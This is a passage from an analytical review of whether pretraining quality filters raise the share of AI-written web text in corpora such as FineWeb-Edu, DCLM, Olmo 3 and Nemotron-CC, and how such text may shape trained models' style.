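| Short, casual messages | Lower the score, especially near the top | Probably lower the score a little |
| Refusals | Lower the score, since they teach nothing | Could raise or lower it, depending on the wording |
| Long explanations | Raise the score if the subject is taught in schools | Raise the score on a wider range of subjects |

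A conversation's FineWeb-Edu score would depend a good deal on its order. The classifier's window would start with the buttons, the complaint about the loaf and the questions about flour, and might end halfway through the explanation. A conversation that opens with a clear question about photosynthesis and a long answer would score much higher. Many conversations would fail because of their subject, since few people go to a chatbot for a primary school lesson. The email to the landlord would get no points for educational value, however well the chatbot wrote it.

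The DCLM classifier averages over the whole page, so a transcript's score depends more on how much each speaker wrote than on the order of their turns. Suppose the words and word pairs in the chatbot's turns contribute −2.5 on average and those in the user's turns −5 (these figures are also invented). The cut-off for the top tenth of web pages in Yu and Xiong's experiment was about −4, so the transcript would pass if the user wrote less than 60% of it. Chatbots usually write far more than their users, so a typical transcript would pass easily on these assumptions.

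By the same arithmetic, speaker labels should matter little. Ten labels in a 1,000-word transcript affect about 1.5% of its words and word pairs. Even if each of these contributed 4 points more than the rest, the average would rise by only 0.06. With a label after every ten words, as in an exchange of short messages, the average would rise by about 0.55, which would increase a page's probability from 0.018 to about 0.03.

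Evidence from human-written pages supports the idea that DCLM's filter accepts conversational text more readily. Wettig and colleagues found that both filters favour question-and-answer forums, but DCLM's keeps far more comment sections. A transcript with one clear question and a full answer resembles a question-and-answer forum page, so it might score well with both filters. A rambling conversation is more like a comment section, so DCLM's filter would be more likely to keep it.

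For Olmo 3, the prediction is much safer, because its classifier's positive examples include real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat. A shared ChatGPT conversation is therefore about as close to those examples as a web page can get. Buttons and notices on the page might lower its score slightly, but such pages should still rank well above average. Olmo 3 repeats the highest-scoring pages up to about seven times, so a few transcripts could have more influence on the corpus than their number suggests.

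Some transcripts will never reach a classifier. If a website loads the conversation with a script after the page opens, a crawler that saves only the original HTML will miss the conversation and keep only the buttons. Rules against very short pages or repeated lines would then probably remove the page. Transcripts that people copy into blogs and forums are more likely to reach the classifier, but the text around them also affects the score.

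Researchers could test the DCLM classifier directly on WildChat, which was not in its training data. They could score complete conversations and the chatbot's answers alone, then compare both with human forum threads on the same questions. The human threads should not come from ELI5, because the DCLM classifier was trained on that forum. Testing Olmo 3's classifier would require different conversations, since its training data may include those from WildChat.

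## Do filtered corpora hold a larger share of AI-written text than the crawl?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the AI-written share of one crawl snapshot before and after a quality filter, which would settle the question. Researchers have good estimates of how much AI-written text the crawl contains, and good reasons to think classifiers favour some of it. But that isn't enough to work out the AI-written share of the filtered text, because AI-written pages also differ from human-written ones in their sites, subjects and age.

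### How much AI-written text enters the filter

The most careful estimate comes from Visokay and colleagues, who sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots dated January 2019 to August 2026. They checked every page with Pangram's open detector, a language model trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. For pages containing English, they also used Binoculars, which needs no labelled examples and measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models.

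Detectors miss some AI-written pages and flag some human ones, so the flagged share of a snapshot is not the true share. If a detector flags a fraction s of AI-written pages and a fraction e of human-written ones, the flagged share is

f = ps + (1 − p)e,

and therefore

p = (f − e) / (s − e).

Visokay and colleagues estimated e, the share of human-written pages wrongly flagged, from snapshots taken before 2022, when nearly every flag must have been a mistake. They estimated s, the share of AI-written pages correctly flagged, from texts of known authorship. The Pangram detector flagged 4.5% of the early English-only pages and about 72.5% of fully machine-written English test texts. With those rates, a flagged share of 27% would imply a true share of 33%. Their full model combines both detectors and lets these rates vary by type of page.

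Their overall estimate of 24% for August 2026 has a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%, and it averages over large differences.

| Pages | AI-written share, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

A site is central here if many other well-linked sites link to it. FineWeb, DCLM and Olmo 3 keep only English pages, so 33% is a better starting point than 24% for a similar pipeline running on a 2026 snapshot. But 33% is the share in the raw crawl. Heuristic filters and deduplication come before the classifier, and nobody seems to have measured how they change that share.

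Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) give a second, much lower estimate in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* They found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages from July 2026. They used the same open Pangram model on 10,000 pages from each of 49 snapshots, but did not correct for its errors. Correcting for them would not by itself close the gap between the two estimates. The model flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and if it caught 72.5% of AI-written pages, the true share would be about 13%.

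The rest of the gap probably comes from how each team used the detector. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Pew Research Center chose a cut-off that matched the results of Pangram's commercial model and used Common Crawl's own text files, which include boilerplate. Visokay and colleagues used a more lenient cut-off, removed boilerplate and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Their procedure is closer to that of a pretraining pipeline; FineWeb's developers, for example, used the same extraction tool. Still, the threefold difference between the two figures for English pages is a reason not to treat either as exact.

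AI-written text is more common among new pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 35% of the July 2026 pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry any date, and those that do may not be typical. Still, if a developer updates an old corpus by adding only new pages, the addition will probably have a larger AI-written share than the crawl as a whole.

### Counting "delve"

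Hugging Face looked for chatbot text in Common Crawl in 2024, while building FineWeb. The team had trained two small models on each of 96 snapshots and noticed that the most recent snapshots produced unusually good models. They wondered whether AI-written text was part of the reason. They didn't trust any detector, so they counted seven phrases that ChatGPT uses often, including "delve", "rich tapestry", "certainly!" and "as a large language model". The frequency of these phrases stayed roughly constant until the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply.

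This was good early evidence that chatbot text was entering the crawl. It could not show that filtering favoured such text, because the team compared different snapshots rather than the same snapshot before and after the educational filter. They published no matching count for FineWeb-Edu.

A matching count would also have been hard to interpret. One of the seven phrases is "it's important to note", which people also use, mostly when explaining things. A filter that selects explanations would make that phrase more frequent even in a 2015 snapshot.

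Phrase counts have become less reliable since then, because chatbots' writing style changes. Bestvater and colleagues found that, on pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes doubled from 5.3 to 11.2 per 10,000 words between early 2024 and early 2026, while typical AI words such as "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal" hardly changed, going from 25.7 to 26.0. Depending on which of these was counted, AI-written text would seem to have doubled or to have stopped growing. The detector flagged 3.8% of .com pages at the start of that period and 9.4% at the end.

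### The missing measurement

No one seems to have published snapshot-by-snapshot detector results for FineWeb-Edu, DCLM or Nemotron-CC that could be compared with these figures for the crawl. The claim that AI-written text makes up a larger share of the filtered corpus than of the original crawl is therefore untested. *SynthSentry* (2026), which introduces a tool for detecting synthetic text in training data, warns that developers must presume any large crawl to be contaminated "to an unknown degree" and argues that they should measure the contamination before training.

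One filtered corpus does hold a larger share of AI-written text than the crawl, but because its developers added such text, not because of classifiers. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which a language model wrote 1.9 trillion. The developers had the model rewrite low-scoring web pages in the style of Wikipedia and turn high-scoring pages into questions and answers, summaries and lists of facts. This added text makes up 30% of the whole corpus and nearly half of its smaller high-quality version. The claim that filtering raises the share of AI-written text concerns only the other 4.4 trillion tokens, which came from the web. Anyone testing that claim with a detector would have to run it on the web text alone, which is possible because the developers released the two parts separately.

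*Data Caricatures* (2025) made this kind of comparison for African American Language, which appeared in 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-V2, a lightly filtered corpus, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a 200-fold difference. The two corpora differ in more than their filters, so FineWeb-Edu's educational classifier may not account for all of the drop. The paper also makes a cleaner comparison between two versions of the corpus C4, one of which excludes pages containing words on a blocklist. Features of African American Language were less frequent in that version.

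A filter can also greatly raise the share of one type of text. *Gaperon* (2025) reports on a set of English and French models. In one experiment, the developers hid benchmark questions in a large web corpus and ranked every document with several classifiers. The DCLM classifier put all the questions from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, in the top 5% of documents. DCLM's threshold keeps the top 10%, so every question would pass, along with about a tenth of ordinary pages. The selection ratio would therefore be about 10, practically the highest possible. The developers conclude that this classifier increases the proportion of leaked benchmark questions.

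Benchmark questions are an extreme case because they closely resemble the instruction data used to train the DCLM classifier, far more than a chatbot's article on a hotel website does. But the experiment shows that the ratios needed for a large effect occur for some texts.

### What different ratios would do

For any starting share and selection ratio, the formula from the first section gives the AI-written share after filtering. The table includes three starting shares because the estimates differ so much.

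| Selection ratio | Starting share 10% | Starting share 24% | Starting share 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 14% | 20% |
| 1 | 10% | 24% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 32% | 42% |
| 2 | 18% | 39% | 50% |

The disagreement over how much of the crawl is AI-written matters about as much as the disagreement over the ratio at which classifiers pass AI-written and human-written pages. With a ratio of 2, half the filtered corpus would be AI-written if we start from Visokay and colleagues' figure for English pages. If we start from Bestvater and colleagues' 10%, the filtered share would be about 18%, which is lower than Visokay and colleagues' figure for the unfiltered crawl.

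None of the experiments so far measures the ratio for a whole crawl. The rewriting experiment with FineWeb-Edu's classifier implied a ratio of up to 1.7, but only for rewritten and original versions of the same pages. The YouTube comments in *One Model Is Not a Crowd* show no sign of a ratio above 1 for educational scores. Neither set of machine texts came from ordinary web publishing, so neither has the real crawl's mix of sites and subjects.

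### Why a preference for the style may not raise the share

Before chatbots, machine-written text tended to be low quality. *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (2020) used scores from a detector of machine-written text to measure poor page quality across a huge web corpus. Chatbots write far better than the programs of that time, so the association has surely weakened. But today's AI-written pages often appear on the kinds of sites, and cover the kinds of subjects, that quality classifiers score low.

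AI-written text is nearly five times as common on .com pages as on .edu pages, so a filter that prefers university sites will tend to lower the AI-written share even if it also rewards chatbot style. This effect is probably modest because there are so few university pages. In an invented pool of 9,500 .com pages and 500 .edu pages, with the AI-written shares in the earlier table, about 28% of the pages are AI-written. If a filter whose scores are unrelated to style or authorship keeps 10% of the .com pages and 50% of the .edu pages, the AI-written share falls only to 25%, which corresponds to a selection ratio of 0.83. A classifier that also passed AI-written pages 1.2 times as often as human-written ones on the same kind of site would cancel out this decrease.

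Forums may add to the effect, since both filters favour question-and-answer pages and people still seem to write most of what appears on Reddit. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that detector scores for Reddit posts and comments were distributed almost the same way in 2024–25 as in 2021–22. The detector worked well on posts but only partly separated human from machine comments, and the researchers say they cannot estimate the machine-written share. Many large platforms block crawlers, which makes smaller forums more important to a pretraining corpus. Those forums may have changed more than Reddit has.

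A page's subject could affect the share of AI-written text much more than the site it appears on, at least in FineWeb-Edu. The least central sites in Visokay and colleagues' sample, where AI-written text is most common, include a dog-walking service in Louisville, a German hair salon and a French roofing contractor. A chatbot may write these businesses' pages very fluently, but the pages are unlikely to cover the school subjects that FineWeb-Edu's filter favors. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a rival web corpus, reports that FineWeb-Edu covers the narrowest range of subjects of all the datasets it compared.

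A classifier could strongly favour chatbot style in every subject and still produce a corpus with slightly less AI-written text than the crawl, if fewer AI-written pages are on the subjects it prefers. As a rough example, suppose FineWeb-Edu keeps 30% of pages on school subjects and 2% of all others. If a fifth of human pages are on school subjects, the filter keeps 7.6% of human pages, close to the 8% of FineWeb that it really keeps. If only 8% of AI-written pages are on school subjects, a filter with no preference for their style would keep 4.2% of them, or 0.56 times the rate for human pages. If their style then made every AI-written page 1.7 times as likely to pass, they would pass at 0.95 times the human rate, and the AI-written share would fall from 24% in the crawl to 23% in the filtered corpus.

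The 8% is a guess, because we don't know how AI-written pages divide among subjects. Visokay and colleagues sorted pages by language, length, domain and position in the web's network of links, but not by subject. If students and content farms publish large amounts of chatbot-written science and history, the true figure could be higher than the one for human-written pages, and subject would then add to the effect of style. Rewriting raised scores in all 26 areas that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested, so the preference for style is not limited to certain subjects.

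The DCLM classifier is less likely than FineWeb-Edu's to reject AI-written pages for their subject. *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a small language model trained on both corpora, contrasts FineWeb-Edu's educational material with the more diverse, conversational styles in DCLM. If a roofing contractor published a chatbot's article called "How to tell whether your roof needs replacing", FineWeb-Edu's classifier would probably give it a low score because of its subject. The DCLM classifier was trained on plain answers to questions about almost anything, so it might give the same article a very high score.

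Su and colleagues found that the two classifiers choose very different pages. They ran both on a 2021 snapshot and collected the roughly 11.4 million pages that either one rated as high quality.

| Rated high quality by | Share of these pages |
|---|---|
| Both classifiers | 10.1% |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier only | 35.4% |
| DCLM's classifier only | 54.4% |

The classifiers' top sites also differ: only 368 appear in the top 1,000 of both. Given so little agreement, one selection ratio is unlikely to hold for all quality classifiers. On the same 2026 snapshot, FineWeb-Edu's filter might lower the AI-written share while DCLM's raises it. The comparison can't show whether this happens, because it used a 2021 snapshot, which contains almost no chatbot text.

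Nemotron-CC combines three classifiers, including DCLM's, and gives each page the highest of its three scores, so a page that only one classifier overrates can still get a top score. But the combination accepts about 25% of tokens as high quality, compared with 9% to 14% for each classifier alone. If a quarter of human pages pass, the selection ratio can be at most about 4.

### Old pools and newer crawls

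*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) puts DCLM's pre-2023 pool at 240 trillion tokens. If 0.2% of the pool's pages were AI-written, even the extreme ratio of 10 would raise that share to only 2%.

The concern arises when developers reuse the classifier on later crawls, as they have done. Su and colleagues applied it to 99 snapshots running to mid-2024. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report imply that roughly 12% of English-only pages were AI-written by then, and about 16% by January 2025. If the classifier kept AI-written pages at twice the rate of human-written ones, their share would rise from 12% to about 21%. Ettinger and colleagues used Olmo 3's similar classifier on snapshots up to December 2024. Newer models use even later crawls. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Korean model, reports that the developers updated their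 English web data to more recent snapshots, mainly by switching to a later version of Nemotron-CC.

These percentages apply to the latest snapshots in each corpus. Most of the snapshots in Nemotron-CC and Olmo 3 predate ChatGPT, so AI-written text must make up a much smaller share of the whole. How much smaller depends partly on deduplication. Hugging Face removed duplicates within each FineWeb snapshot but not between snapshots, because models trained on the result did better. A human-written page that has been online since 2013 can therefore appear in FineWeb dozens of times, while an AI-written article from early 2024 can appear only once or twice. Su and colleagues removed near-copies across all the Nemotron-CC snapshots, which leaves about one copy of each page.

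Suppose each human-written page appears in 20 snapshots and each AI-written page in two. Removing duplicates across snapshots would multiply the odds that a document is AI-written by 10, before any classifier scored a page. The real factor is certainly smaller, because plenty of human-written pages are new and many old ones disappear or change. But someone comparing a raw collection of snapshots with a finished corpus could easily attribute this increase to the classifier. Comparing raw and retained pages from a single recent snapshot would avoid most of the problem.

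### Repeating the best pages

Olmo 3's developers repeat the highest-scoring pages. Whether this raises the AI-written share depends on where AI-written pages rank.

The table compares two invented cases under a simplified version of the scheme. In one, AI-written pages are common at the very top of the ranking. In the other, they rarely score badly but rarely score very well, as the machine-written YouTube comments did on overall quality.

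| Score band | Copies of each page | Human pages | AI-written pages, many at the top | AI-written pages, mostly in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Lower middle | 1 | 40% | 40% | 75% |
| Upper middle | 3 | 15% | 30% | 14% |
| Highest | 7 | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| Average copies | | 1.20 | 2.00 | 1.24 |

If the developers kept one copy of every page above the lowest band, the selection ratio would be 1.33 when many AI-written pages score at the top and 1.5 when most score in the middle. With repetition, the ratios become 1.67 and 1.03. If AI-written text started at a 24% share, repetition would raise its share after filtering from 30% to 34% in the first case and lower it from 32% to 25% in the second. Weighting by score therefore amplifies a preference for chatbot text only if that text gets the highest scores.

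There is some reason to expect Olmo 3's filtering to raise the share of AI-written text, because the classifier's positive examples include ChatGPT conversations, and explanatory articles by chatbots share much of their wording with those conversations. Olmo 3 also ranks pages within topics, so a chatbot's article about travel is compared only with other pages about travel, whereas FineWeb-Edu's filter is more likely to reject it because of its subject. Of the filtering recipes discussed here, Olmo 3's is the most likely to raise the AI-written share if applied to a 2026 crawl.

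Other developers have adopted the method. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a version that divides web text into 20 equal-sized quality tiers and sets the number of repeats for each. In trial runs, the best setting kept the top three tiers for the smallest models and the top six for the largest. For the final model, the developers kept nine tiers, or 45% of the web text, because they expected the trend to continue. If each page appeared once, keeping 45% of human text would limit the selection ratio to about 2.2, though repeats can push it higher.

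Mohri and colleagues found a more extreme version of the same trend. They trained models of different sizes on small samples of the DCLM pool, with and without filters, and the unfiltered text gave the best results once the models were large enough and trained for long enough. A developer who dropped the classifier for this reason would no longer be selecting for chatbot text, but would still keep the share of AI-written text already in the crawl, which may be a third for English pages in 2026.

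## What does a larger share of assistant-style text do to the trained model?

Researchers usually study this question by deliberately adding a particular kind of text to a training mix. These experiments are the best guide to what the style does, and they suggest that adding some of it improves benchmark scores but that adding more soon stops helping. However, the researchers know how much text they have added and can remove it, whereas a developer whose filter happens to favour chatbot prose may not know it is there, and nobody has checked whether it is accurate or varied.

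### More conversation, written by people

One experiment changed the style of the training text without using a chatbot. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) describes BeyondWeb, a method that the data-curation company DatologyAI uses to generate training text. The researchers first estimated how much of the web is conversational, meaning any back-and-forth between speakers or between questions and answers. Their estimate using GPT-4o was about 2.7% in a sample of 10,000 RedPajama documents. The format classifier from *Organize the Web* gave 3.67%, counting audio transcripts, customer support pages, FAQs and question-and-answer forums.

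The team then trained billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each. They drew extra pages from those four formats and filled the rest of the mix with random RedPajama pages.

| Conversational share | Average accuracy on 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 3.67% (unchanged) | 43.2% |
| 10% | 43.5% |
| 20% | 44.0% |
| 50% | 44.1% |

The total gain is 0.9 percentage points, and nearly all of it appears by the time the share reaches 20%. A quality filter would probably produce a smaller gain. If it kept conversational pages at twice the rate of other pages, their share would rise from 3.67% to about 7%, which is less than the first step in the table. Even keeping them at ten times the rate, about the most that DCLM's threshold allows, would raise their share only to 28%. So extra conversation probably explains little of the benefit of filtering, which fits Nait Saada and colleagues' conclusion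 that filters help mainly by rejecting bad pages.

The benchmarks are also narrow. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers, so those scores don't measure how the model writes.

Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of machine authorship. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of web text scored 46.2%, and one trained twice on half of that text scored 45.5%. The researchers then kept that half and replaced the other 10 billion tokens with text that Llama-3.1-8B generated by continuing the remaining documents in the same style. A model trained on this mix also scored 46.2%. Machine-written text in ordinary web style therefore raised the score about as much as new human text did, although Llama was trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and its continuations may have added knowledge from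 that training.

### Mixing rewritten pages with original ones

Niklaus and colleagues tested text much closer to a chatbot's. In their FinePhrase experiments, they had a small Gemma model rewrite high-scoring educational pages in the four teaching formats. They then trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, either all rewrites or half rewrites and half original pages. The average below covers 12 tests, including the common-sense test HellaSwag.

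| Format | Average, mixed | Average, rewrites only | HellaSwag, mixed | HellaSwag, rewrites only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | 15.31 | 15.20 | 7.68 | 6.99 |
| Table | 14.83 | 13.74 | 7.38 | 6.05 |
| FAQ | 14.45 | 13.12 | 7.70 | 6.63 |
| Tutorial | 14.30 | 12.32 | 7.71 | 6.39 |

The original pages alone averaged 11.82, so every mixture scored higher than either the original pages or the rewrites alone. For the maths-problem format, the mixture's advantage over the rewrites alone was only 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. DCLM's corpus averaged 13.77, below every mixture but above three of the four sets of rewrites alone. The two formats most like a chatbot's explanation, the FAQ and the tutorial, had the lowest averages and gained the most from being mixed with the original pages.

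Models trained only on rewrites did badly on HellaSwag, partly because the rewrites were made from educational pages. Models trained on DCLM's corpus scored 9.25, while those trained on the original educational pages scored only 7.51. Training on pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier had rated 0 or 1 gave 8.95, although these pages give worse results on nearly every other test. Selecting educational pages therefore lowered the score by about 1.4 points, and rewriting them lowered it by a further 0.5 to 1.5. When Niklaus and colleagues mixed the tutorials with DCLM's pages instead of educational ones, the score rose from 7.71 to 8.87.

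The gains also need careful interpretation because most of them come from SQuAD v2, a test in which the model answers questions about a passage. On that test, the maths mixture beat DCLM by 11 points and the FAQ mixture beat it by nearly 8. These differences account for about 70% of the maths mixture's total gain across the 12 tests and all of the FAQ mixture's. Training on millions of questions with answers exposes a model to the format of such a test. Niklaus and colleagues themselves warn against confusing the general quality of training data with its resemblance to a benchmark.

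A small share of rewritten text can produce most of the gain in benchmark scores. With a better rewriting model, SmolLM2, the average score over the four formats was 15.1 when rewrites made up 10% of the tokens. It rose to 16.8 at 60% and stayed close to that up to 90%. The original pages alone averaged 11.8, so the first 10% supplied about two-thirds of the improvement. If a filtered crawl contained an undetected 10% of similar text, and that text were as good as these rewrites, it could raise benchmark scores noticeably.

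In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of test formats by measuring how well models predicted ordinary English text. They trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on unfiltered Common Crawl text, synthetic text or a mixture. At large data budgets, models trained on a mixture with one-third rewritten web pages reached the same prediction loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on the crawl alone, but rewritten pages alone were no better than the crawl.

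The same study also had a model write "textbooks" from keywords, without a source page. These are probably a better stand-in than rewritten pages for the chatbot-written articles that people publish. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook the crawl after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds did worse than the crawl, and textbooks alone did worse still. The researchers see some of the patterns predicted by theories of "model collapse" (a loss of quality or variety when models learn from other models' output) in the textbook mixtures. They found no such decline with rewritten pages.

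A filter with a selection ratio of 2 could make 50% of a 2026 English corpus AI-written. Kang and colleagues tested shares above and below 50% but not 50% itself. They also generated their textbooks from varied prompts aimed at different audiences, while web publishers have no reason to vary their prompts.

### From the filtered corpus to the model's own writing

Benchmarks don't measure whether a filter's biases show up in what the model writes. Mansour and Heckel (2024) studied a closely related question in *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*. They trained a small language model to identify which of several web corpora a passage came from. Although all the corpora derive from Common Crawl, the classifier distinguished C4 from FineWeb with 87% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Two machine-learning researchers who tried the same task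 averaged 63%, taking about an hour and a half over 100 passages.

The most relevant pair of datasets is FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, because they differ only by the educational filter. The classifier told their passages apart correctly 78% of the time. Even a perfect copy of the filter would reach only about 96%, because roughly 8% of FineWeb's pages pass it. Another model can therefore detect the filter's effect in single passages. However, subject matter could account for much of that effect, since Mansour and Heckel found that FineWeb-Edu contained an unusually large amount of science and education.

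DCLM's corpus is even easier to recognise, with at least 97% accuracy against every other corpus. This is weak evidence about its quality classifier, because DCLM's text-extraction tool often inserts blank lines between sentences, which can make the text recognisable.

Next, the researchers took three models, each trained on one corpus: Falcon-7B on RefinedWeb, DCLM-7B on DCLM's corpus, and a 1.8-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu. None had been tuned as an assistant. The researchers generated 8,192 passages from each model, starting from a single token, and used the classifier they had trained on the original corpora to classify the passages.

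| Text to classify | Corpora | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | All three | 89.8% | 33% |
| Passages written by the three models | All three | 89.2% | 33% |
| Original passages | RefinedWeb and DCLM | 99.0% | 50% |
| Passages written by untuned models | RefinedWeb and DCLM | 97.4% | 50% |
| Passages written by tuned models | RefinedWeb and DCLM | 89.1% | 50% |

The text a model generates evidently retains features of its training corpus, and most of these features remain after tuning. A language model predicts its training text best when it produces each kind of text about as often as the corpus contains it. Mansour and Heckel tested this with two models whose mix of training sources was public, using a classifier to sort the generated passages by source. For most sources, the proportions roughly matched the training mix, although the classifier confused C4 with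 other Common Crawl text.

A filter with a selection ratio of r multiplies the odds that a page in the corpus is in assistant style by r. If assistant style behaves like a source, the filter should multiply the odds that the model continues a page in that style by about the same factor. Suppose a model trained on the unfiltered crawl would continue "Why do leaves turn yellow?" in assistant style 20% of the time. With an r of 2, a model trained on the filtered crawl would do so about 33% of the time, assuming the ratio is the same for pages that begin with such a question as for other pages.

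These experiments did not measure assistant style, so it remains an inference that a model picks it up from its training text. The classifier could be recognising blank lines or science vocabulary, which a model can learn from a corpus without learning to write like a chatbot. But the result rules out one possible objection, that a model averages over so much text that differences between filters disappear.

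### Base models that already behave like assistants

A base model has finished pretraining but has not been tuned as an assistant. If chatbot text in the crawl affects models, some base models should behave like chatbots, and newer ones should do so more than older ones. Several people have reported this behaviour, but most of the cases have other explanations.

*Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, tested three base models and their chat versions on 100 harmful requests. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%. A reply counted as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI".

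Two of the base models, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, were released after ChatGPT. The third, LLaMA 1, was trained only on earlier text and still refused about half of the requests. A reader then tried Pythia, also trained on text from before ChatGPT. It refused 13% of requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", and all of them when the prompt also described a polite AI assistant. A base model can therefore refuse requests without training on chatbot text, by predicting what an assistant would say, and that prediction depends heavily on the prompt.

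The date of the training text may matter more for how the models refuse. Qwen and Gemma often refused much as a chat model would, whereas LLaMA 1 gave short, blunt replies or responded that it did not understand. This would be expected if ChatGPT's answers were in the later models' training text. But LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the request.

The developers' deliberate choices are a simpler explanation for Qwen's behaviour than a quality classifier that favours assistant-style text. Readers of the post pointed to the technical report on Qwen's successor, Qwen2. Its developers included "high-quality multi-task instruction data" in pretraining, as they had with earlier Qwen models. Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of their corpus, which could also make refusals more likely without such a classifier.

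*The Unconditioned Distribution of Current Open LLMs* (2024) used a different test, giving models an empty prompt and recording the single most likely text. The Llama 3 base model produced a multiple-choice arithmetic question with its answer, Phi-3 produced a coding question with a ChatGPT-like reply, and Mistral's base model began an article on the ten best things to do in Tulsa. Phi-3's developers are known to have used a lot of synthetic text. Because the web contains so little instruction-style text, the paper's author infers that Llama 3's developers also added instruction data.

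The test is easy to run but unreliable. For example, a version of Mistral tuned on OpenHermes's instructions and answers produced an article about building a birdhouse. The most likely text is also not typical, so the author suggests drawing many samples instead.

Some models reportedly claim to be ChatGPT or to come from its maker, OpenAI. In the Hugging Face discussion *Llama-3-8B thinks it is built by OpenAI*, yuchenlin posted an exchange in which Meta's model named OpenAI as its creator. One comment took this as a sign that Meta had included collections of ChatGPT conversations in pretraining. Another suggested that the model might have picked it up from Reddit posts and other web pages that quote ChatGPT. The exchange fits both explanations equally well.

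*Trained with chatgpt outputs*, another discussion on the same site, gives slightly better evidence that the habit can come from pretraining. A developer of Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral, attributed its ChatGPT-like descriptions of itself to the base model. The tuning data came from a set whose creator had aggressively removed such statements, and other models built on Mistral had the same problem. But the developer thought the tuning data was only "mostly" free of references to OpenAI, so any that remained may have contributed. Mansour and Heckel show DeepSeek-V3 calling itself ChatGPT too, but they tested a tuned model and suspect that its tuning data included GPT-4o's answers.

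Other evidence suggests that base models do not contain a finished chatbot. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in the internal activity of two tuned models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, that corresponds to their assistant character. Shifting the base models' activity in this direction made them describe themselves more like helpful people. The paper concludes that the assistant character builds mainly on human characters already in the base model, and that tuning later adds associations such as being an AI.

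Two other studies suggest that base models need only a little help to act like assistants. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) found that untuned models were poor assistants, but that a fixed prompt with a few well-styled examples got suitable answers from them. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) found that models tuned on answers alone, without the instructions, could follow a wide range of instructions. Both methods supply the assistant style, so they don't show how a base model behaves unprompted.

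None of these studies compares models trained on the same crawl with different filters. The models differ in age, size and developer as well as in their training text, so even a clear trend over time would not show that filtering caused it.

### Useful material or inherited habits?

The benchmark results could justify filters that keep assistant-style text. In Kang and colleagues' study, models learned faster with some rewritten text. The study measured how well they predicted ordinary prose, so practice with test formats can't explain the gain. Every mixture in the FinePhrase experiments beat DCLM's corpus. A clear explanation of photosynthesis is probably good training material whether a teacher or a chatbot wrote it, and a filter that rejected all fluent text would lose much human writing.

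This argument is strongest for text like that in the experiments, which was mostly rewritten from existing pages and so took its facts largely from the source. A chatbot's article for a content farm may have no source. The textbook results suggest that text written without a source is still useful in moderation, but the researchers designed their prompts for variety.

Longer training runs offer some evidence that variety matters. Maini and colleagues found that rewriting pages only as questions and answers gave early gains that then levelled off, while their own mixture of styles kept improving. Models trained on rival datasets sometimes got worse in very long runs. But DatologyAI sells the method that performed best, and one of the rival datasets, Cosmopedia, has only 27 billion tokens. The longest run needed about 400 billion, so the model must have read Cosmopedia roughly 15 times. Repetition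 could explain that decline as well as uniform style does.

Niklaus and colleagues also argue that variety matters more than correctness. Of 10,000 maths problems written by a Qwen model, 7,619 began with the same ten characters. SmolLM2's problems had far more varied openings and more arithmetic mistakes, but models trained on its rewrites scored higher, averaging 16.55 over the four formats against 14.49 for Qwen's. The Gemma results weaken this argument, because Gemma's openings were almost as varied as SmolLM2's but models trained on its rewrites averaged only 14.72.

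There is firmer evidence that one model's habits can transfer to another, at least when the transfer is deliberate. Mansour and Heckel tuned a Qwen model on 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers, after which a strong classifier's accuracy in telling the two models apart fell from 97% to 80%. Pretraining on scattered web pages is a much weaker form of imitation, but it involves far more text. A later version of their paper, *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, also reports that a corpus's distinctive features can make a model generalise less well to other corpora.

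The two views are compatible. A model could score higher on every benchmark here and still write in a narrower range of styles, because none of the benchmarks measures that range. Later tuning will give most models an assistant's style anyway, so the loss of range would matter most to people who want a base model to write like someone else, such as a novelist or a forum user.

AI-written text that developers didn't choose to include also makes it harder for them to control how much of it their corpus contains. Kang and colleagues found that the best share of rewritten text was around 30%. If a developer uses that share, but 20% of the web text in the other 70% is already AI-written, then 44% of the corpus is machine-written while the developer believes the figure is 30%.

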